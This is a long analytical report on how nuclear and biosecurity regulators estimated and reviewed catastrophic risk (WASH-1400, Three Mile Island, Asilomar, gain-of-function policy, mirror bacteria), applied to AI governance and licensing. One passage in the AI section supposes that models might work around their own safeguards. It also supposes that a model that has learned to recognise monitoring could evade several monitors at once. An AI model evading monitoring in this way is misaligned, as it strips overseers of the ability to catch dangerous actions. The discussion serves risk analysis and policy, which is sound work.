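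The shared cause also changes which improvements help most. If failures were independent, a third pump would halve the frequency of core melts. With the shared cause, it cuts the frequency by only 7%, and better maintenance would reduce it much more. Real plants have shared causes of failure. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to test for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, of which Bartel counts 628 as important to safety.

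### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study, which took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited Rasmussen, wondered whether they dared to start before they knew how to do it. The team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It combined the possible radioactive releases with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 cases.

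The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that is about one chance in 200 each year. Most melts would kill nobody, because the containment would hold long enough. The worst case the study calculated was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

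The estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) could not have come from operating experience. American commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a meltdown. That record shows with 95% confidence only that meltdowns are rarer than about one in 67 reactor-years. The estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference came from the model.

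The executive summary set these risks beside more familiar ones.

| Event in the United States | Average gap between events killing 100 or more | Killing 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

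The comparison was misleading in at least two ways. It counted only deaths soon after the accident. The team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, but the table omits them. The comparison also put figures from records, such as those for plane crashes, beside figures from a model. The team gave its probabilities an error range of a factor of five in either direction, which later reviewers thought much too narrow. The estimates left out sabotage and other deliberate acts.

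The study was more open than any before it. In August 1974 the AEC circulated a draft to environmental groups, industry and other critics. It received about 90 letters of comment, and the final version had a new appendix answering them. But the team worked mainly at AEC headquarters under a staff director from the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. When the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, announced the first results to Congress, she compared the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Rasmussen's team made no judgment on whether the risk was acceptable, and wrote that "a broader segment of society" should decide.

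### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

By then Congress had abolished the AEC because its duties to promote and regulate nuclear power conflicted, and had given regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Opponents kept attacking the study. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of it as proof that reactors were safe. That year Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, held hearings and asked for an independent group to rewrite the study's summary. The NRC's chairman instead offered a technical review of the whole study.

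Seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis spent a year reviewing WASH-1400. In September 1978 they endorsed its method and recommended that regulators use it more. They praised the fault trees and the mapping of accident sequences. But they judged that the report greatly understated its uncertainty, so that nobody could tell whether the central figure was too high or too low, and that it handled fires, earthquakes and human error poorly and was too optimistic about evacuations. The summary claimed far more than the analysis could support. Lewis told the commissioners that the uncertainties were too large for WASH-1400 to help in judging civilian reactors.

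In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It also called the original peer review inadequate and warned against using absolute values of risk uncritically. Newspapers reported this as the collapse of the study.

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The main pumps for the secondary cooling system stopped, and maintenance errors kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve then stuck open while the control panel showed it as closed. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that the core needed. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen this sequence of events and had not studied that reactor design. But it had found that small coolant leaks like this one were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on. Lewis's group had repeated this finding six months before the accident and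 added that regulators had not given small leaks enough attention.

The accident restored confidence in the study's method, but it was weak evidence that the estimated frequency of core melts was too low. American reactors had by then run for perhaps 450 reactor-years. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one so soon was about 2%, or 11% at the top of the team's error range. The worldwide record also suggests that the estimate was too low. By 2011 power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and the cores of five large ones had melted or been destroyed, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 3,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000 if the three at Fukushima count as a single event because they had the same cause, a tsunami. These plants had different designs and regulators, so the comparison is rough. But Robert Budnitz, who served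 on the Lewis review and later held a senior post at the NRC, considered the study's frequencies "more or less right", as quoted by Bartel.

The NRC's second study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and was published in final form in 1990. Where data were lacking, for instance on the pressure at which a containment building would burst, NUREG-1150 used expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting judgments. The experts were trained in estimating probabilities, then studied the evidence and discussed it. Each expert separately gave a range with written reasons, and the answers were averaged with equal weights. Reviewers had criticised how an earlier draft used expert judgment, so much of the work was redone, and further panels reviewed the new version before publication. The average estimate for Surry, leaving out earthquakes and fires, was one core melt in 25,000 years, with a 90% range from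 about one in 150,000 to one in 8,000. The central figure was close to the 1975 one, but readers could now see how uncertain it was and whose judgments it relied on.

### Hearings, secrecy and reform

Opponents of a plant could also challenge its licence at a hearing. American law lets people whose interests a licence may affect request one, usually before a board of one lawyer and two technical experts. They must raise specific objections and support them, and they can bring their own witnesses and documents, including the published risk studies. In 2015 the environmental group Riverkeeper submitted WASH-1400 as an exhibit in the hearings on renewing the licences at Indian Point, near New York City.

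Openness has since declined in some respects. An event tree shows which combinations of failures would melt a core, and a saboteur could use that information as well as an engineer. The NRC took its website down in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and restored it with fewer documents. In 2004 it closed its online library for another security review. It still withholds its detailed risk models of individual plants from the public, so outsiders can check the method but not most of the current results.

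They also have trouble judging the plant owners' calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the calculations ignored the spent fuel stored at each site. WASH-1400 had dismissed accidents with spent fuel as unlikely and small. In 2004, the NRC issued guidance on the quality of risk calculations, which addresses part of the complaint.

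In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broad reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in Executive Order 14300. The order set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors, required the NRC to streamline public hearings, and cut the work of its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum. It also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due by February 2026 and final rules by November 2026. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of the commissioners. When government funding lapsed, the NRC stopped normal operations but announced that essential work under the order would continue. Supporters of the reform think the old process did more to block new reactors than to prevent accidents. Critics worry that fixed deadlines and fewer outside checks will recreate the conflict of interest that existed at the Atomic Energy Commission.

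### Safer plants or fewer plants

The argument that openness made plants safer starts with what the critics got right. Challenges to the emergency cooling systems led to long public hearings in 1972. The refusal to release the WASH-740 update led to WASH-1400, and complaints about WASH-1400 led to the Lewis review and then to research on fires, earthquakes and human error. Secrecy did serious harm in the Soviet Union. A 1983 test had shown Soviet specialists that inserting the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986.

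But regulators were slow to act on some of the published dangers. WASH-1400 identified the loss of all electric power at a plant as an important risk in 1975, but the NRC did not adopt a rule on it until 1988. The warning about small leaks also had little effect until the accident at Three Mile Island. Much of the improvement in safety therefore probably came from the accident, with regulators using the published studies to decide which risks to examine.

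Opponents of the open process point to plants like Shoreham on Long Island. Its owner finished it at a cost of about $6 billion, but local officials refused to take part in the evacuation plan, and the plant closed without selling power commercially. Delay is expensive when a company is paying interest on a half-built reactor. Stopping nuclear plants also causes more deaths if utilities burn coal instead, since coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

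Hearings cannot explain the whole decline. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, a period of high interest rates and slowing demand for electricity. France built more than fifty reactors with much less public argument, and none has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. This suggests a country can run reactors safely without American-style hearings, although the French designs came from an American company and French engineers could read the American studies.

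On this evidence, publishing the calculations and having outsiders review them was clearly useful and had few drawbacks. The 90 letters and the Lewis review did not delay any plant. The case for trial-like hearings on each licence is weaker, because they caused much of the delay and it is hard to name an important hazard that only a hearing uncovered.

### A probability of losing control of AI

Some people want AI developers to publish a figure like Rasmussen's. In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, urged AI companies to calculate what he called the Compton constant, the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb project. After interviewing him, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the project's physicists would have stopped if the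 chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, later denied that there had ever been any real chance of ignition.

In a September 2026 post, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, cited a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. Such an estimate is one person's overall judgment, and these judgments are unreliable. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The median estimate was 5% among those asked whether advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, but 10% among those asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, even though the second event is included in the first and so cannot be more likely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction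 from AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong records put it at 0.38%. Months of argument between the two groups barely narrowed the gap.

The obvious objection to calculating a figure for AI risk is that AI has no failure statistics and no agreed model of what causes failures. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, support quantitative modelling but accept most of this objection. Developers fit an AI model's internal structure to data rather than designing it part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour.

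Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count either, and Hanauer thought they would have to learn by trying. But the team had several advantages over AI analysts. It had failure records for pumps and valves, and drawings that showed which parts depended on which. It knew how much radioactivity a reactor held, and that a large release required the fuel to melt. The plants it studied would stay much the same for decades, whereas developers replace AI models within months. The team also left out deliberate acts, which AI analysts cannot do because they are worried about criminals who look for the weakest safeguard and about models that might work around their own safeguards.

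Shared causes are therefore an even greater problem for AI than for reactors. Suppose that a developer runs three monitoring programs, each of which misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss one action in 1,000. If a tenth of each program's misses have a cause common to all three, perhaps because the same company trained them on similar data, all three miss about one action in 93. A model that has learned to recognise monitoring could evade all three at once, and nobody has the data to estimate how often this would happen.

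Misuse risk is easier to estimate than loss-of-control risk because analysts can at least draw an event tree for misuse, while they do not agree on what the branches are for loss of control. In the misuse tree, someone wants to cause harm, obtains a model, gets past its safeguards, completes the technical steps and carries out the attack. Trials such as Active Site's measure one of these branches, and police records provide some evidence about intent to cause harm. Estimates for biological and cyber misuse could become roughly as good as those in WASH-1400 within a few years.

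Publishing such calculations would still be useful if developers showed the whole tree, the range at each branch and the names of the people who supplied the judgments. Outsiders can't check a percentage on its own, but with these details they could find missing branches or false assumptions of independence, as Lewis's group did.

### Numerical limits on AI risk

Regulators could also use a published probability to set a legal limit. In 1986 the NRC set a goal that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death. When Rasmussen's team wrote, accidents killed about one American in 1,600 each year, so the goal would allow an added risk of about one in 1.6 million a year. Aviation regulators also use a numerical target, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar system for AI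 in which developers would model their risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They add that nuclear power and the other industries they studied all combine probabilities with fixed requirements.

American legislators have so far defined AI disasters mostly by their size. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition sets no minimum probability. A developer and a regulator could agree that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such an incident and still disagree about whether the definition covers that risk.

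A numerical limit on AI risk would settle less than it seems to. Suppose the limit is one disaster in 10,000 years, and an assessor is 90% sure that a model's risk is one in a million per year but gives a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The most likely value is a hundred times below the limit, but the average, about one in 1,000 per year, is ten times above it. Whoever chooses which value to compare with the limit therefore decides whether the developer may release the model. When experts are this uncertain, the average depends almost entirely on the pessimistic scenario, which also has the least evidence behind it. For now, numerical limits on AI risk would work better as targets, with developers required to explain any they miss, than as tests that a model passes or fails.

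### A nuclear-style regulator

Khanna called for a nuclear-style AI regulator in June 2026. LawAI notes that officials had already considered compulsory licensing modelled on drug approval, and that the White House had recently ordered a voluntary programme, whose details it has since kept secret, to test models' hacking abilities before release. In September Khanna repeated the call for an agency like those for nuclear power and aeroplanes, then gave CNBC a summary of a planned bill. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the agency would license both the training and the deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. The bill would also ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards existed, require liability insurance before release, and make it a crime for employees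 to disable safeguards.

In June 2026, commenting on a different federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, self-improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The objection applies here too, because an agency cannot easily license a model without a written standard to judge it against. The institute also warned against cancelling state AI laws before the federal methods exist, because neither would protect anyone in the meantime.

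The AEC licensed commercial reactors for well over a decade before anyone could calculate the chance of a core melt. It relied on deterministic rules, and several of Khanna's proposals are also deterministic, such as standards for kill switches and for keeping test systems off the internet. An inspector can check whether a laboratory's test machines have an internet connection without knowing the probability of disaster. The absence of failure statistics is therefore a good argument against numerical limits but a poor one against licensing. Without those statistics, though, it is harder to know which rules matter. The AEC concentrated on large pipe breaks for years while small leaks were the greater danger, and an AI agency would probably make similar mistakes.

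*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The writers doubt that governments could copy international nuclear controls, because software is harder to track than uranium, but those who discuss domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic. Several want a single outside body with a clear mandate, and some suggest that public inspectors do the most safety-critical tests while private firms audit a company's governance and security. The recurring reasons to doubt the comparison are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it changes quickly and that private companies hold most of the expertise.

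Independence matters most for the honesty of the estimates. The US Atomic Energy Commission's estimates suffered because the people producing them also wanted reactors built. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a framework under which the US government's AI testing centre would develop its measures with the firms it would measure. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a commission of several members, perhaps five, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days, in a public and a classified version. Sunstein would give it powers to investigate, demand reports and issue emergency orders, but is unsure whether it should license models or take funding from AI companies.

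Sunstein would prefer the commission to be independent of the president, but thinks recent Supreme Court rulings probably prevent this. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss its members without good cause, but no court could enforce the promise, so a commissioner who published an unwelcome estimate would depend on the president's goodwill to stay in office.

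## Biosecurity: review of dangerous research before it is done

Nuclear regulators judge plants whose behaviour engineers can largely calculate from the drawings, whereas reviewers of dangerous biology often judge experiments that scientists want to do because nobody knows how they will turn out. The reviewers read the plan, estimate what could go wrong, and then approve the work, require stronger containment or refuse it. People would know about an epidemic that an approved experiment started, but if reviewers refuse an experiment that would have led to a vaccine, probably nobody will ever find out. It is therefore hard to tell from reviewers' records whether they are too strict.

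### The 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

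In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, several of whom used the technique themselves, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on their judgment of a possible risk that nobody had demonstrated.

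Researchers seem to have complied. The moratorium was narrow, and the signatories wanted an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow it. Most of the laboratories also depended on public grants and on their colleagues' good opinion. The Future of Life Institute asked much more of competing AI companies in its 2023 pause letter, and they carried on training.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most were biologists, but a few lawyers and physicians also attended, as did some journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Nobody represented laboratory technicians, local residents or environmental groups. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The narrow agenda helped participants agree in less than four days, but it reduced the problem to accidental escape, which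 biologists could claim to solve by themselves. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that would use the new recombinant DNA methods.

The participants agreed to sort experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and to require stronger containment for the higher classes. Some barriers were physical, such as sealed rooms with filtered air, and others were biological. At the meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the use of bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants thought that a few experiments, including some with DNA from the most dangerous microbes, should not be done with any containment then available.

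This scheme only required risk estimates good enough to rank the experiments, not knowledge of the probability of a disaster. The participants could revise the ranking later.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. A researcher copying DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* could work at P1 with an ordinary laboratory strain. DNA from most mammals required P3 and a weakened strain with no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. DNA from monkeys or humans required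 either P4 or a strain that had passed further tests. The committee reasoned, plausibly but with little evidence, that DNA from our closer relatives was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people.

At first nearly all the committee's members were scientists. In 1978 the government enlarged it and added more members from law, ethics and public life. The committee met in public, and the NIH published proposed changes to the guidelines for comment before adopting them. From the late 1980s the committee also publicly reviewed proposals to put genes into human patients. The NIH ended those reviews in 2019, renamed the committee and broadened its advisory role.

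The committee could not read every proposal in the country, so the guidelines gave much of the work to local biosafety committees at universities and institutes. The government later defended the same approach for other risky research in the Federal Register (2014), arguing that institutions know their own research best. Institutions also have an interest in approving that research, since a university that turns down a project may lose the grant. Outside members and public records partly address this conflict of interest. On its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page, NIH tells local committees to post the minutes of every meeting since 1 June 2025 on a public website.

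The 1976 guidelines, much amended, are still in force. They apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so using these techniques triggers review even when the danger is small. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement. The draft would cover all laboratory research with biohazards at institutions that receive NIH money, including work with unmodified disease-causing microbes, and would reduce the paperwork for low-risk projects. Institutions would no longer send NIH a yearly list of committee members but would have to keep a current list online, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). The consultation closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet issued a final version.

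### A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the summer of 1976 Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, held public hearings at which Harvard biologists argued on both sides. The city council asked for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work and later extended it. The city also appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

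The board's members included a nurse who was also a nun, a structural engineer, a physician and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. They spent more than 100 hours on the review, visited laboratories, and staged a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides questioned each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under conditions stricter than the NIH's. These included more testing of the bacteria, a community representative on the university's biosafety committee, and a city committee to oversee the work. The next month the council wrote these conditions into law and banned P4 work.

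This board followed the argument and didn't panic, contrary to what many scientists had expected of lay people. Its members asked each side for reasons and added monitoring where the answers were uncertain, which didn't require them to redo the biology. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, so the law evidently didn't drive the industry away, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies in any case. The board had advantages that are hard to reproduce. It dealt with one laboratory in one city, scientists were willing to explain the work, and it had months to decide.

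### Relaxing the rules

Evidence soon began to favour looser rules. Specialists in gut infections concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic microbe. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH then tested one of the original fears directly. Under maximum containment, they put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. None of the mice became infected, although small doses of the virus itself infect mice easily. Critics replied that mice did become infected when the researchers injected them with some forms of the copied DNA.

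The NIH exempted a large group of experiments from the guidelines at the start of 1979 and moved most work with the standard strain to the lowest containment level in 1980. Some scientists then proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee decided to keep them compulsory for NIH-funded research. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the moratorium as a mistake.

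It is unclear whether the rules prevented any harm. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research, but that would also be true if the experiments had been safe all along. The rules probably delayed some useful work by a few years. Precautions cause less delay when someone is responsible for checking whether they are still needed. These rules were fairly easy to relax because the NIH paid for research on the danger and the committee kept revising the guidelines.

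### The 2014 funding pause

The next major dispute was over gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes this work as altering microbes or toxins in ways that make them more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the public controversy began in 2011, when scientists announced a laboratory-made bird-flu virus that could pass between mammals.

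In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and government scientists discovered forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. In October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later let roughly half continue.

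Published estimates of the danger varied widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby started from four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at American high-containment laboratories, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. They put the chance that one worker infected with a transmissible new flu would start a widespread outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Since such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, the higher risk figure meant an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

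Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands who had led some of the bird-flu research, replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk far smaller. He lowered the estimated accident rate to account for each layer of protection and concluded that an outbreak would happen about once in 33 billion years. But one careless or dishonest worker could defeat several layers at once, just as a single fault can disable several pumps in a nuclear plant.

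### The Gryphon study

To settle the matter, the NIH commissioned a risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, a post critical of government policy, notes that the study was more than 1,000 pages long and had three chapters on risk and one on benefits.

Gryphon's analysts modelled an accident as a chain of events in which a mistake or equipment failure infects a worker, the infection spreads locally, and the outbreak escapes control. They compared the results for natural and modified strains. They also studied theft and deliberate release. They assessed the benefits qualitatively, using published research and interviews, because they had no reliable way to estimate the number of future vaccines or lives saved.

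The main numerical results were comparisons, because the analysts judged the evidence on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would infect workers. They found that only some modifications would add much to the risk. Certain natural strains that laboratories already kept, such as the 1918 flu virus, were so dangerous that a modified virus would usually need several harmful traits to be worse.

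A ratio of risks isn't enough to decide whether an experiment should happen. If a modification makes a pandemic ten times as likely, and the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected number of deaths still depends on the original risk. The modified virus would cause an average of 100 deaths a year if the original risk is one in a million per laboratory-year, and 10,000 if it is one in 10,000. Gryphon's ratios were compatible with either figure, and nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits because there was no number for the benefits. Critics also disliked the NIH's part in the study, since it had funded much of the research in question. Arguably the most useful finding was that good data on laboratory accidents were missing. Regulators could have begun collecting them decades earlier, as aviation regulators did.

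The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, used the study in its recommendations of May 2016. The board thought that most gain-of-function research needed no extra review, but it wanted reviewers to examine experiments likely to produce a microbe both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people before anyone funded them. Reviewers would consider, among other things, whether a safer experiment could give the same answer and whether the benefits justified the risk. The board also accepted that some studies should not be done at all, and asked for an outside advisory body, with public involvement, to keep the policy under review.

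### Unnamed reviewers and the 2024 rules

In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review system for research expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A funding agency such as the NIH referred proposals to a panel in the health department, and the panel advised on whether to fund them. The department didn't name the panel's members or publish their reasons.

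The panel approved two bird-flu projects in 2018, and the public learned of this from a journalist at *Science* in February 2019. Officials said publishing the reviews could reveal applicants' confidential ideas to competitors. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that people worldwide would bear the risk and had a right to know why officials had accepted it.

The panel also relied on funders to refer the right projects, and it received only a handful in its first five years. After Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, where a laboratory had received American money to study bat coronaviruses, critics asked why the panel had never reviewed that work. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals, but the reliance on funders for referrals is a problem either way.

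The Biden administration announced broader rules in May 2024. According to an NIH notice, one category covered research on a longer list of dangerous microbes and toxins, if others might misuse the results, and a second covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to a *Science* report reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). In an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would still tell the public little about the research it reviewed.

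### From review to a funding ban

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update* said that in the meantime the agency would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and intended to suspend existing funding for it. The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

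The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The ban can apply to research on any disease-causing microbe or toxin, whereas the 2024 rules relied partly on a list of specific ones.

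A researcher must judge whether a project might produce one of these outcomes and certify the answer. If it might, the researcher and a local committee write a full assessment of risks and benefits before the project can receive funding. A single federal board then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency whether the project falls under the ban. The board may also check up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers answered no, which addresses the old problem of cases that never reached a reviewer. Anyone who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

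| | 1976 guidelines | 2017 review | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Use of recombinant DNA | Likely creation of an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Possible production of one of seven outcomes |
| Who reviews | Local committees, with a national committee for hard cases | Health department panel, on referral from the funder | Local committee, then one federal board |
| Main question | How much containment? | Do the benefits justify the risk? | Does the project fall under the ban? |
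| What the public can see | National meetings, minutes and proposed rule changes | The criteria, but no names or reasons | A yearly report, with exemptions |

The yearly report is more than the 2017 system offered, but the board may leave out security-sensitive and confidential business information, and the policy does not require it to explain each decision. The board must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy does not specify that the names will be public. Local committees need at least five experts, but the government only encourages institutions to include residents on them. The agencies that fund the research set up the board, which officials call an independent third party. An expert in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) asked who would choose the board's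 members.

Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argues that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

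Some evidence supports these worries. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, notes that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused and that about half of them involve tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so a laboratory strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, includes no NIH guidance on the policy and describes the flagged research as still paused. For now, many scientists cannot continue these projects or find out exactly what would make them acceptable.

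### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists, some of whom had once hoped to create mirror cells, published a technical report of about 300 pages with their warning. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

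They argued that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that its natural enemies might not attack it. It could therefore cause fatal infections in many species and persist in the environment, and nobody could recall it once released. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders not fund such work. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because it could lead to longer-lasting drugs.

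Critics objected that the danger of mirror bacteria was speculative, that a ban so far in advance was premature, and that it could scare funders away from the useful chemistry. Few defended making the bacteria. Some also worried that a long public report would draw attention to the idea. Huxiu reports that scientists are still divided over a ban at this stage.

The dispute over mirror bacteria is harder to settle by experiment than the one over recombinant DNA. In the 1970s, NIH scientists could test a feared combination on mice inside a sealed laboratory. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but a decisive test of a mirror bacterium would require making one. The case for restraint therefore depends mostly on how bad the outcome could be and how little people would lose by waiting. The loss seems small today because most of the expected medical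 benefits come from the molecules, but that would change if someone found an important use for the whole organism.

The July 2026 policy included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban, about 19 months after the warning. Publishing the warning early helped, because no large group of laboratories or companies depended on the work yet. But the ban covers only federally funded research, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation.

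### Assessing an AI model before training

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed a similar advance review for AI. Companies would first have to tell the government about any planned frontier training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment covering the abilities they expected, their security and their testing plans, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expected the burden to be small, because only a few companies could afford such runs and they already planned them carefully. Amodei's 2026 outline would start assessment when training begins.

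The main difficulty is that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A virologist's plan names the virus and usually the trait under study, whereas a developer's plan describes data, methods and computing power. Belfield therefore uses the amount of computation as a proxy for danger, with extra scrutiny above 10²⁶ operations. The proxy is crude, because the amount of computation doesn't show whether a model will be good at biology or at hacking, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for this approach.

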